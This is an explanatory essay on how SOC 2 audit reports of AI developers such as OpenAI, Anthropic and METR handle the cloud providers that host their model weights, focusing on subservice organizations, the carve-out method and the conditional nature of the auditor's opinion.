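# How SOC 2 reports of AI companies treat the cloud providers that host their models

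## What a SOC 2 report says and who relies on it

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect the systems it runs for its customers. A control can be anything from a lock on a door to a quarterly check of who still has access to a database. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and the company hires an independent accounting firm to examine it. In these reports, the company is called the service organization, its customers are user entities, and the accounting firm is the service auditor.

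Developers of AI models obtain these reports too. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a report covering 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. OpenAI's products run largely on other companies' machines, and its *Security & privacy* page describes the hosts as "trusted cloud providers". Those machines must hold the model's weights in memory to answer a user's request.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring. The files are large but can still be stolen, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

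A bank's security officer, or an official who drafts rules for AI companies, might read a developer's SOC 2 report to find out whether its model weights are safe. The developer owns the weights, but another company owns the building, servers and disks that hold them and employs the staff with physical access to the machines. How much the reader can learn about that company's work depends on choices the developer's management made before the audit began.

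### The parts of a report and its types

Few SOC 2 reports are public, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has posted its own. METR has about 30 staff and does not develop frontier models. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) shows the standard form. It covers METR's evaluation platform, most of which is hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS).

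The document has four sections. The first is a letter from the service auditor, Insight Assurance, stating what the firm examined, what it left out and what it concluded. The second is management's assertion, a single page on which METR confirms, to the best of its knowledge, that its description of the system is accurate and its controls are suitable. The third is the system description, also written by METR, which lists the services, promises to users, infrastructure, software, staff roles, kinds of data and main procedures. The AICPA's description criteria (DC section 200) specify what it must contain. The fourth lists each of the AICPA's criteria for controls alongside METR's corresponding controls.

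The company writes the account that the auditor gives an opinion on, and it also decides much of what the auditor examines. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), a guide for companies planning a report, management selects the services, the categories of criteria, the type of report and the period, and decides how to treat suppliers. Two SOC 2 reports can therefore differ greatly in scope. METR left its developer sandboxes and non-production accounts out of scope and chose one category, security, while OpenAI chose four categories.

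SOC 2 reports come in two types. A type 1 report contains the auditor's opinion on the design of controls at a single date. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For example, a company's policy might be to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. For a type 1 report, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and would achieve this if staff followed it. For a type 2 report, the auditor would typically also pick a sample of people who left during the period, look up when their accounts closed, and record any that stayed open longer than a day.

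METR's report is type 1. It is dated 1 August 2025, though Insight Assurance signed it only on 16 December, and the opinion on design is that the controls would do their job "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". OpenAI's report is type 2, so it is much stronger evidence about daily practice. The length of the period it covers also matters. When the format was new, Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) noted that nobody had settled on a minimum useful period, and left the choice to management. OpenAI's previous report covered six months and the current one covers twelve.

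A SOC 3 report is the public relative of a type 2 report. It contains an opinion on whether the controls worked, but only a short description of the system and no list of tests. Companies can post it on a website. The Journal of Accountancy article warned that in many cases a SOC 3 report would not give readers enough detail about the controls. (SOC 1 reports deal with controls that bear on customers' financial statements and have little to do with model weights.)

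### What "reasonable assurance" means

A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not certainty, and is not a finding that the system is secure. In METR's report, the phrase applies to both the audit and the controls. Insight Assurance planned its work to get reasonable assurance that METR's description and the design of its controls met the criteria "in all material respects". The controls themselves only have to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its commitments. Readers therefore have to allow for uncertainty in both, and the auditor's letter doesn't quantify either. The letter does list the usual reasons why controls fail, including human error and people getting around them, which a thief of model weights would try to do.

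AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains that in a SOC 2 examination, a company's controls must serve its commitments to customers and the related system requirements. Those commitments usually appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements. Customers mostly want promises about their own data, and METR's list of commitments includes encryption of customer data. Model weights belong to the developer, so whether the examination covers them depends on what the developer has promised and where management draws the system's boundary.

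They could count. OpenAI says on its security page that it is committed to protecting "our customer and user data, models, and products", and a public statement of that sort can be a commitment in the AICPA's sense. Only people with access to the full report can check whether OpenAI's auditor treated it as one.

### Who reads the report

Most readers of a SOC 2 report are customers or prospective customers of the company it covers. A company that hands work to a supplier still answers for that work to its own board, regulators and clients. As KPMG puts it, "Technology and processes can be outsourced; risks and accountability cannot". A SOC 2 report spares each customer from sending its own inspectors, and *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) describes buyers who increasingly rely on these audits to judge a vendor's security. Some accountants warn in a Journal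 of Accountancy item, "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility", that the push for high-volume work may compromise quality and objectivity.

The auditor and the company agree to restrict the full report to certain readers, because someone who knows little about internal controls could easily misread it. METR's list consists of its management, its users and business partners, prospective users and partners, the practitioners who serve them, and regulators, all presumed to know enough about the service and the limits of internal control. The list does not include legislators' aides or academics who study AI security, but METR published its report anyway. OpenAI gives its report only to authenticated users of its portal.

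Many people in policy will therefore see a SOC 3 report at best, or just a sentence on a web page. OpenAI, for example, says on its website that an outside auditor has examined the infrastructure behind its programming interface and business products, and has checked what OpenAI calls "our controls" against the standards of the industry. This refers to OpenAI's controls, not those of its cloud providers, although a reader could reasonably take "infrastructure" to include the data centers.

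### The criteria the auditor applies

The controls must meet the AICPA's numbered trust services criteria, which fall under five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The common criteria, numbered CC1 to CC9, apply to all five categories and are enough for a report on security. Each of the other four categories adds its own criteria. The AICPA includes trade secrets and intellectual property among the information that the confidentiality category can protect, so model weights would qualify if the developer designates them as confidential.

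Four of the common criteria bear most directly on weights in a rented data center.

- CC6.1 deals with logical access, which means access through software: accounts, permissions, encryption and the keys that go with it. An intruder who reads the weights over the network with a stolen password has defeated controls of this kind.
- CC6.4 deals with physical access. The company "restricts physical access to facilities and protected information assets" to authorized personnel, and the criterion gives data centers and backup storage as examples.
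- CC6.5 deals with disposal. A company may stop protecting a piece of hardware "only after the ability to read or recover data and software" from it has diminished and nobody needs it any longer. A worn-out disk that once held weights is the obvious case.
- CC9.2 deals with suppliers. The company "assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners".

The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion to illustrate what a good control might look like. They are not requirements, and an auditor need not check that a company has addressed every one. In the 2020 text, encryption of stored data appears only as a point of focus under CC6.1, for use where the company's own risk assessment makes it appropriate. Someone who wants to know whether a developer encrypts its model weights has to find that control in the description, because a reference to CC6.1 alone doesn't establish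 it.

The current edition of the criteria is AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)*. The 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria, which date from 2017. Even so, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022) advised companies that they might have to change their controls and disclosures.

The AICPA proposed a larger change on 28 October 2026, when it put a new set of criteria out for comment in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that comments close on 15 January 2027 and that the new criteria, if approved, would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. The draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. In its webcast on the changes, *The future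 of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 engagements, whereas the current criteria are also used for other kinds of engagement.

The draft has new points of focus on AI, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and the management of training data. Umesh does not list theft of model weights, so protection against it would presumably still fall under the general access criteria. The AICPA is also revising its description criteria, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported on 17 November. That proposal could matter more for cloud hosting, because readers learn from the description what a company leaves to its suppliers.

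### Who is responsible for what in the cloud

A company that rents computing power also hands the provider part of the responsibility for its security. AWS calls this split the "shared responsibility model", and its post *New whitepaper available*, which announces a SOC 2 guide for customers, presents the model as something customers build on. How the responsibilities are divided depends on the service.

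When a customer rents a virtual machine on AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), for example, AWS guards the building, maintains the physical server and runs the software that divides the server among several customers. The customer is responsible for everything inside the virtual machine, which includes installing and patching the operating system, creating accounts and deciding which programs run. If a developer loads model weights onto such a machine and forgets to patch it, the developer is responsible for the resulting vulnerability.

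With a managed storage service such as Amazon's S3, AWS takes on more responsibility. It runs the operating system and the storage software, copies the files across disks and replaces the disks that fail. It is also responsible if a technician walks out of the data center with a disk. The customer still decides what to store and who may read it, so a developer that leaves a folder of model weights open to the internet is responsible for the exposure. Both have a role in encryption, since AWS supplies the tools and the customer has a say in who holds the keys.

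METR uses both services, and its description divides the work in much this way. AWS maintains the servers, is responsible for their physical security, and destroys old hardware. METR reviews AWS's audit reports and analyzes the risk of relying on AWS at least once a year. For the production servers, then, AWS does the practical work under CC6.4 and CC6.5, and METR keeps the oversight under CC9.2. But one sentence in the description also makes AWS responsible for "designing and configuring" METR's system architecture within AWS, which is ordinarily the customer's job. That may just be boilerplate, but it is a reason to read these descriptions closely.

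The AICPA's rules let a company treat a supplier like AWS in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the company describes the supplier's services but leaves the supplier's controls out of both the description and the examination. Under the inclusive method, the company includes the supplier's relevant controls in the description, and the auditor examines them together with the company's own.

METR carved AWS out of its SOC 2 examination, so the auditor, Insight Assurance, wrote that the examination "did not include the services provided by the subservice organization", meaning AWS. On AWS's servers, METR mainly risks exposing evaluation results and its research partners' confidential information, which can include the existence of an unreleased model. A frontier developer may keep the model itself on a cloud provider's servers. When a developer stores its model weights with a hyperscaler (one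 of the largest cloud providers, here AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), which protections for the weights have not been examined by any auditor, and what other evidence could cover those protections?

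## When a cloud provider counts as a subservice organization

METR calls AWS a subservice organization, a term the AICPA reserves for one kind of supplier. An AI developer's electricity company, payroll processor and recruitment agency are ordinarily just vendors. The developer has to monitor its vendors under CC9.2 but can otherwise say little about them in its SOC 2 report. For a subservice organization, the developer has to disclose what the supplier does and either carve the supplier's controls out of the examination or include them.

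### The AICPA's test

Under the AICPA's description criterion 7, a supplier is a subservice organization if the company needs the supplier's controls, "in combination with" its own, to provide reasonable assurance that it will keep its service commitments and meet its system requirements. The accounting firm BDO's 2023 webinar *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* quotes part of the criterion. If the company could keep its commitments without relying on the supplier's controls, the supplier is a vendor.

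A supplier's size and price don't determine whether it is a subservice organization. A hyperscaler that hosts only a developer's recruitment page could be a vendor, while a two-person firm that shreds the developer's old disks could be a subservice organization. *The Difference Between Subservice Organizations and Vendors* (2022), by the audit firm Schellman, uses disk destruction as an example for companies that have promised customers to purge or destroy data. Because the test refers to commitments, two developers can classify the same supplier differently. For example, a developer that promises round-the-clock service may need a data center's backup generators, while one that promises only confidentiality has much less reason to take them into account.

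The AICPA explains the test at greater length in a guide it sells to auditors. Paragraphs 2.06 to 2.10 of the 2018 edition cover controls at subservice organizations. The next edition, *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), gives criteria for identifying these organizations, and Grant Thornton's *What Businesses Need to Know About SOC 2 Developments* says this edition clarifies how they differ from vendors. Identifying them still takes judgment, and the accounting firm KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* (2023) calls the language "very subjective", though it adds that the guide helps.

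Accounting firms turn the test into checklists, which differ slightly. Under Schellman's, a supplier is a subservice organization if its controls are necessary or if customers need a description of its services to understand the system. Schneider Downs requires both conditions, but it also accepts a contract that obliges the supplier to perform certain controls as sufficient alone.

Suppose an outside firm tries to break into a developer's network once a year and reports its findings. Customers may need to know about these tests to understand the developer's security, but the developer's staff decide what to fix. The testing firm could be a subservice organization under Schellman's checklist, but under Schneider Downs' it would be a vendor unless the contract said otherwise. Schellman's summary, however, considers only whether the outside firm's controls are necessary, which fits criterion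 7 better. The disagreement hardly matters for a company that hosts model weights, because customers need to know about the host and the developer needs its controls.

Schneider Downs gives the example of a supplier that monitors a company's computer logs. If the supplier analyzes the logs and alerts the company to problems, it performs the control itself and is a subservice organization. If it only produces summaries that the company's staff review, it is a vendor. The same distinction would apply to a security firm that watches a developer's network for large outgoing transfers, which might be someone copying model weights. The firm would be a subservice organization if it were responsible for noticing the transfer, and a vendor if the developer's staff were.

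That example also shows why classifying providers takes more than listing the obvious hosts. BDO tells companies to list all the applications and tools that support their controls, including those for reporting, incident management and automation, and to ask whether each provider is a vendor or a subservice organization. It asks the same about outside specialists who operate controls. A developer might rent its GPUs, the processors that run large models, from one company and rely on another to check employees' logins. Both companies could then be subservice organizations.

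### Who decides and what the auditor checks

The company's management decides whether a cloud provider counts as a subservice organization, as it decides the rest of the report's scope. According to Schneider Downs, the auditor can help with the classification, but management makes the final decision. Management also chooses between the carve-out and inclusive methods for each subservice organization, according to an AICPA comparison of examinations that the Department of Labor (2022) published with testimony on the cybersecurity of health plans. The comparison shows that management has no such choice in a different AICPA examination, which covers a company's whole cybersecurity risk management program. The description in that examination has to address every control in the program, including those that third parties perform.

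The auditor can still challenge management's decision, because the auditor's opinion covers whether the description meets the description criteria. A description is defective if the developer needs its host's controls but leaves the host out. The 2018 guide addresses a similar omission. Its index, as copied in pbookshop's *Subject Index*, lists sample paragraphs for auditors to use when a client omits complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs), the controls a company assumes a carved-out supplier operates. But an auditor who starts from management's list of suppliers could miss one that management forgot, and an outsider with only the finished report would have trouble noticing the omission.

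Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) explains that, under the 2022 guide, a criterion remains relevant even when a third party operates everything the company uses to meet it. The company has to describe how it meets the criterion through that third party. A developer that owns no data center therefore can't mark CC6.4, which covers physical access, as not applicable. A reader who finds "not applicable" beside CC6.4 in a cloud-hosted developer's report has reason to ask the developer why.

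Management must still oversee a host classified as a subservice organization, whether the report uses the carve-out or the inclusive method. Linford & Co, an audit firm, writes that companies using the carve-out method often wrongly conclude that anything to do with the supplier is out of scope. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the auditor determines under a carve-out whether management's monitoring of the supplier is appropriate.

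### Where frontier models run

Anthropic's cloud providers are the easiest to name because Anthropic publishes a list of its subprocessors, the companies that process customer data on its behalf. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, has a copy from 21 July 2026 that names 20 companies. It lists Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure as cloud infrastructure for all products worldwide, and Palantir's federal cloud service for one product, Claude for Government. Azure is the newest of the first three, added in March 2026.

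For the other large developers the best public guide is their own announcements, which date quickly.

- OpenAI once used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. By the end of 2025 it had also signed large contracts with Oracle, AWS and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs.
- Google DeepMind is part of Google, and it trains and runs the Gemini models on Google's own chips in Google's data centers.
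- Meta builds data centers for itself but also rents. In September 2025 it agreed to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave.
- xAI built its Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024.

None of this shows where a given model's weights are stored today. Press releases about computing contracts describe the money, megawatts and chips involved, and a developer can move a model between hosts without announcing it.

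Anthropic's list covers subprocessors, which are a different category from subservice organizations, so it is less precise for this purpose than it looks. Subprocessor is a term from data protection law, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and concerns people's data. The list therefore includes Stripe for billing and Intercom for user support, though neither has any obvious reason to hold model weights.

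A company can also hold model weights without handling any customer data. A developer might rent a cluster only to train models, or keep spare copies of the weights with a storage company. It might also test an unreleased model for months before any customer uses it. A list of customer-data processors need not cover the machines that run an unreleased model, even though that model may well be the one a thief wants most.

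In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, another GPU cloud company. Fluidstack is not on the July 2026 list. The sites may not have been running yet, or they may have been running but held no customer data. Readers can't tell from the list which explanation is right, or whether the sites held model weights.

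Being on the list also doesn't prove that a company has the weights. "Cloud infrastructure" could mean that Azure runs every Claude model, runs a few of them, or stores conversation logs while the models run elsewhere. A security assessment needs firmer evidence, even though the first reading is natural for a company that rents so much computing. It would also need to establish which version of a model is in which region, whether the stored copy is encrypted, and who has the keys.

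The system description in a SOC 2 report is a better place to look, since the company has to describe the infrastructure behind its service. But it only has to describe the system it has put in scope, so the description could leave out a training cluster that holds the same weights but is out of scope.

### Rented machines and leased buildings

Renting GPU machines is the clearest case, because the developer relies on the host to keep intruders out and to destroy worn-out disks. Schellman gives cloud hosting as a standard example of a subservice organization because the customer could not practically maintain such controls for the provider. The *2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2025) of ContractPodAI, which sells AI software for managing contracts, names Azure as the subservice organization for its cloud hosting, and METR's report names AWS. CoreWeave would also be a subservice organization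 for a developer that rented from it.

A developer that stores an encrypted backup of its model weights with a cloud provider, and keeps the only key on its own premises, can reasonably argue that the provider is only a vendor rather than a subservice organization. Anyone who steals the disk gets nothing useful, so the developer can claim that its own control is enough to keep the weights confidential. This argument is much weaker for a model in use, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights to produce an answer, and the developer then depends on the provider's hardware and on whoever can access it. If the developer has also promised availability, it needs the provider to keep the machines running, which encryption can't ensure.

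A developer that leases a building and fills it with its own servers and disks installs, repairs and disposes of that hardware itself. The landlord's remaining responsibilities depend on the lease.

Some landlords sell a full data center service, with guards, badge readers, cameras, cooling and backup power. Schellman treats a data center provider as a subservice organization because it is responsible for physical and environmental security. A landlord that provides this service is a subservice organization even if it never touches a server. The developer might put its racks in a locked cage and keep the key, but the guard at the front gate would still be part of how the developer restricts access, which is the situation the words "in combination" describe.

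At the other end, a landlord might provide only an empty building. If the developer employs its own guards and installs the locks and generators itself, it may not need any of the landlord's controls. The landlord is then closer to a utility company, which Schellman gives as a common example of a vendor. If the developer used a contract guard firm instead, the same question would arise about that firm. So when a developer's publicity mentions "our own data center", readers can conclude little until they know who controls physical access.

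Whether a developer leases data center space or rents machines matters a great deal for auditing the security of its model weights. In leased space, the developer controls how staff handle disks and who may open a server, so its auditor can examine those controls. On rented machines, those controls belong to the host, and the examination excludes them if the report carves out the host.

### A developer inside a cloud company

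If Google is the service organization and the report covers a service that runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models in Google's data centers, there may be no outside supplier to carve out. The guards and disks belong to Google, so the auditor would have to examine physical security as part of Google's own controls, to the extent that the service's commitments require it.

However, the AICPA's definition, as the Department of Labor's comparison gives it, allows a service organization to be a segment of an organization. Management could therefore, in principle, draw the boundary around the division that offers the model and treat the division that runs the data centers as separate. Readers would have to check which legal entity and services the description names before assuming that common ownership means the report covers both divisions.

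Common ownership also doesn't put the model weights in scope. Google could commission a thorough report on a service it sells and leave the research clusters that hold its next model outside the system boundary. Meta or xAI could do the same if they sought a report on a service in facilities they own and run.

### When the cloud sells the model

Some cloud providers sell access to other companies' models. AWS does this through Amazon Bedrock, and Google and Microsoft have their own platforms. When a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS makes the commitments about the service, so AWS is the service organization and the bank needs AWS's report. Anthropic's SOC 2 report covers a different system, the one Anthropic operates for its direct customers.

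Customers can buy OpenAI's models under either arrangement, from OpenAI itself or from Microsoft through its Azure OpenAI service. The business software company Salesforce has a separate page for each on its website of audit documents for customers. Its *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI offers a report covering January to June 2025. Its *SOC 2 Report* page for Azure OpenAI offers one covering April 2024 to March 2025, so the two periods overlap by only three months.

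The OpenAI and Azure OpenAI pages have almost identical terms of access. Material on the OpenAI page is confidential to OpenAI, and material on the Azure OpenAI page is confidential to Microsoft. Readers may use it only to evaluate the service for their own company or its affiliates. A bank considering both services could therefore read both reports, but a policy researcher who wanted to compare how OpenAI and Microsoft protect the model weights could not.

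Microsoft can be either the service organization or the supplier being classified. It is the supplier when OpenAI, as the service organization, runs its own service on Azure machines. When Microsoft sells the same model through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft is the service organization, and the AICPA's test applies to OpenAI. If OpenAI hands over a finished model and Microsoft's staff do everything else, Microsoft may not need OpenAI's controls to keep customers' data safe, and OpenAI could be an ordinary vendor. If OpenAI's staff monitored the service for misuse or could log in to repair it, Microsoft might well depend on OpenAI's controls, which would make OpenAI a subservice organization.

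A model sold through both OpenAI's own service and Azure OpenAI needs a copy of its weights in each system, and a thief could steal the model from either one. OpenAI's report has no obvious reason to cover the copy in Microsoft's service, because OpenAI doesn't provide that service. Microsoft's report should cover the system that holds the copy, but the customers who read it mostly want to know about their own prompts and documents. The contract between the two companies requires Microsoft to protect the weights for OpenAI. The auditor of Azure OpenAI would examine that duty only if it were also part of the commitments or requirements of the service Microsoft describes.

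## How the carve-out method limits the auditor's opinion

A developer that carves out its cloud host excludes the host's controls from both the system description and the auditor's examination. According to Linford & Co, a single report may carve out some suppliers and include others.

### What the developer must still disclose

Under description criterion 7, a developer that carves out its host has to disclose the service the host provides, the trust services criteria that the host's controls help to meet, and the types of controls it assumes the host operates, which are called complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs). But under the inclusive method, the developer has to describe the host's specific controls.

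Under a carve-out, the reader learns only the general type of control, such as "The host restricts entry to its data centers." The specific controls might be that guards check a badge and a fingerprint at every door, and that a manager reviews the list of badge holders each quarter. An inclusive description would include such details and also cover the relevant parts of the host's infrastructure, software, staff, procedures and data. Without that information, a reader can't tell how many of the host's employees could open a server that holds model weights, or who supervises them.

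The description must also cover the controls the developer uses to monitor the host, as Schneider Downs notes. A white paper, Schellman's *What SSAE No. 18 Means for the SOC 1 Reporting World*, gives examples of monitoring:

- checking the supplier's output against other records
- sending the supplier questionnaires or holding regular discussions with its staff
- visiting its sites
- having the company's internal auditors test its controls
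- following customer complaints and regulators' reports about it
- reading its SOC reports.

Some ways of monitoring a cloud host give a developer much stronger evidence than others. An internal auditor who tests how the host destroys its disks sees the evidence firsthand, while an employee who reads the host's SOC 2 report relies on another accounting firm's work. In either case, the developer's outside auditor checks whether the monitoring took place and was adequate, but doesn't inspect the host.

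The developer also has to explain how it handles the risks of using the host, which Moss Adams counts among the disclosures that the AICPA clarified in its 2022 guide. If the developer changes hosts during the period of a type 2 report, the description should include the date and what was different afterward, according to Linford & Co, which gives a move from AWS to Azure as an example of a significant change. The description would still not cover the new host's specific controls.

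A developer may leave out its host's controls, but it may not conceal that it uses the host. This principle appears in *AI 18*, an auditing interpretation (hence "AI") that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public-company auditors, still publishes. If a company conceals a supplier that does significant work on its customers' transactions, the auditor may have to give a qualified opinion, finding the description fair except for a stated problem, or an adverse opinion, finding that it is not fair. By the same reasoning, a developer that concealed its use of Azure could receive either opinion even if all of its own and Azure's controls had worked.

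### How the condition enters the opinion

The AICPA's guide for auditors includes a model for carve-outs, the *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*. In the standard wording of carve-out reports, the auditor names the supplier's service in the scope paragraph and states that the examination did not include that service and that the auditor has not evaluated the design or operation of the complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs).

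The auditor then concludes that the developer's controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that it kept its commitments, if the CSOCs also worked throughout the period. The conclusion also assumes that customers operated the controls the developer expects of them, such as telling the developer when an employee no longer needs access.

Management's assertion contains the same conditions. In a carved-out report, the auditor and the developer therefore both assume that the host's controls work without vouching for them, and the host doesn't sign anything. Under the inclusive method, the opinion covers both the developer and the host, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains.

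OpenAI's SOC 3 report for October to December 2022, which the auditor signed in April 2023, is a public example of a carve-out at a frontier developer. OpenAI carved out Azure, and the auditor wrote that it had not evaluated Azure's controls. The auditor's conclusion that OpenAI's controls were effective held only if the controls OpenAI assumed Azure had in place were effective too. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so this condition presumably covered most of the physical security of the machines that ran OpenAI's models.

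The report period includes the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by then but did not release it until March 2023. However the report treated Azure, there was no obvious reason for a report on the services customers were using to cover the weights of an unreleased model. The report is evidence of how a carve-out works, but OpenAI has added several hosts since 2022, so it is weak evidence of the company's security today.

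### What a reader can infer from the opinion

The logic is easier to see with letters. Let D mean that the developer's controls worked, P that the controls it assumes at the provider worked, and G that the developer kept its commitments. Assume that customers did their part. In a type 2 report with a carve-out, the auditor gives reasonable assurance of two claims about controls:

- D
- if D and P, then G.

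Together these imply "if P, then G". They don't imply G. A reader who wants to conclude that the developer kept its commitments needs evidence for P, which has to come from somewhere other than the auditor's opinion. (The "if … then" is also looser than in formal logic, because even controls that work give only reasonable assurance.)

The opinion can be correct even when P is false. Suppose the host's checks on its staff fail during the period, and this lets a technician steal the model by copying a disk of unencrypted weights. The auditor would still be right that the developer's own controls worked, and that they would have been sufficient had the host's controls worked too.

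A type 1 report covers only the design of the developer's controls, so D also becomes an assumption, and a reader has to find evidence for both D and P.

P also covers more when a developer uses several hosts, because a thief needs only one copy of the model. Suppose, for illustration, that four hosts each keep a copy of a developer's model, and a reader thinks each host has a 95% chance of protecting its copy for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 81%. If the developer has carved out all four hosts, the auditor's opinion doesn't help the reader estimate any of the four probabilities.

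The developer's monitoring of its host is a partial exception, since it is one of the developer's own controls but concerns the host's controls. If the auditor finds that the developer's staff read the host's audit reports carefully and followed up on problems, the reader has some reason to think they would have noticed a serious weakness, at least if those reports disclosed it. This evidence about the host's controls is indirect, and its strength depends on what the developer's staff could see.

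#### Misreading the opinion as a guarantee

Readers misunderstand the auditor's opinion if they take its conclusion as unconditional, because it assumes that the cloud provider's controls, which the auditor did not test, are effective. Short statements about compliance make this mistake easy. For example, TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from the program that certifies cloud services for Texas state agencies, describes Claude for Enterprise as hosted in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed" production environment.

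If Anthropic carved out its cloud providers, its auditor assessed only Anthropic's part of the environment and assumed that the providers' controls worked. An official who doesn't know this could reasonably read the phrase as an assurance about the building, the servers and the people who maintain them, even if the phrase is accurate.

#### Misreading the carve-out as a finding against the provider

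A carve-out does not mean that the auditor found a problem with the provider, though readers unused to audit reports may take "We have not evaluated" as a warning. Management chooses the carve-out before the audit, and the auditor would use the same wording regardless of the quality of the provider's controls. An auditor that finds a serious problem describes it and modifies its opinion.

The inclusive method is rare with large cloud providers, so readers can infer very little about P from a developer's decision to carve one out. A carve-out could be a bad sign if the developer could easily have included the provider but refused.

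Carving out the host can also make comparisons between developers unfair. If a developer runs its own data center and the report covers it, the auditor tests the badge checks and lists any lapses as exceptions. If another developer rents similar space and machines and carves out the host, the auditor's test results leave out lapses at the host. The second report may list fewer exceptions even if the host's security is worse, and a reader who compares the counts would then draw the wrong conclusion.

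### What developers publish about their current reports

OpenAI restricts access to its latest SOC 2 report but publishes a list of the products the report covers. *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists the API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, among the products in scope for SOC 2 Type 2. Customers can check whether the report covers a product they buy, but the list has no entry for model weights, training clusters or cloud hosts, so it doesn't show which parts of each product the auditor examined.

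In June 2026, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry on a website that tracks vendors' certifications, listed a public SOC 3 report as downloadable from OpenAI's portal. OpenAI's announcements on the portal cover its SOC 2 reports for 2025 and 2026 but don't mention a SOC 3 report. A current SOC 3 report would be useful to outsiders because the auditor's letter should show whether OpenAI still carves out its hosts.

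Anthropic's public help page gives less detail. It lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs readers to the Trust Portal for copies. The page omits the period the Type II report covers and the treatment of Anthropic's cloud providers.

On these pages, neither company states whether its current SOC 2 report uses the carve-out method. It is unlikely that both persuaded their hyperscalers to take part in an inclusive examination, but this is an inference.

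### A method designed for other readers

Accountants developed the carve-out method before cloud computing existed, for audits of companies that process financial transactions. From the early 1990s, auditors examined such companies under a standard called SAS 70. SAS 70 reports were mainly intended to inform the auditors of the customers' financial statements, according to the AICPA's *Service Organizations* (2002).

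The PCAOB uses the example of a bank's trust department that pays another company to process its data. If a pension fund has the trust department look after its investments and the data processor records a trade incorrectly, the fund's accounts may be wrong. The fund's auditor therefore has to understand the trust department's controls and may also have to understand the data processor's.

In a SAS 70 carve-out, unlike in a modern SOC 2 report, the trust department listed only the objectives that its own controls were meant to achieve. The PCAOB's sample scope paragraph states that the auditor's work "did not extend to controls of the computer processing service organization", but it does not include a condition that those controls worked.

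A developer can't drop a criterion from its SOC 2 report because a cloud host does the work, since the AICPA sets the criteria. CC6.4, which covers physical access, still applies even when the host handles all of it, so the auditor's opinion has to assume that the host does its part.

The modern form is the result of two revisions. In 2010 the AICPA replaced the SAS 70 rules for service auditors with SSAE 16, published as *Reporting on controls at a service organization* (2010). A November 2008 draft already required management to sign a written assertion and kept the company's monitoring of a carved-out supplier within the auditor's scope.

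SSAE 16 covered controls relevant to customers' financial reporting (Safari Books Online, *AT 801 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization*). SOC 2 reports, launched the following year, applied the carve-out to security and the other trust services categories. SSAE 18, which took effect in May 2017, combined the attestation standards and introduced CSOCs. Schellman expected this to make companies' monitoring of their suppliers more prominent in reports.

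The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is revising the attestation standards again. The board issued drafts in February and March and asked for comments by 30 June, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

The original readers of these reports could do more work if a carve-out left them without enough evidence. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, the pension fund's auditor may contact the trust department or the computing company for information. The auditor may also ask for a service auditor to do further work, or visit either company and carry out the procedures in person. An auditor who still lacked evidence could decline to give the pension fund a clean opinion. The fund could also compare the results with its own records of contributions and payments.

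A bank's security officer who is considering an AI service can question the developer, ask for the host's own SOC 2 report, and advise the bank not to buy. But the bank has no record that would reveal a theft of model weights. The theft would not disrupt the service either, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

A legislator's aide or an academic has no contract with the developer or the host, and so has almost none of these options. In comments on the 2008 draft, GAO (2009), the audit office of the US Congress, warned the AICPA that service auditors' reports could spread widely "regardless of any restrictions stated in the report". It recommended that auditors alert readers that a report might not suit people who don't understand the engagement. Such a warning might stop readers from mistaking "if P, then G" for G, but it would give them no evidence for P.

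There is a good case for the carve-out, because a hyperscaler has so many customers that it would be wasteful for every customer's auditor to examine the same data centers. Anyone who reads the auditor's letter can see the condition, and the arrangement is reasonable for large customers, who can follow up on that condition.

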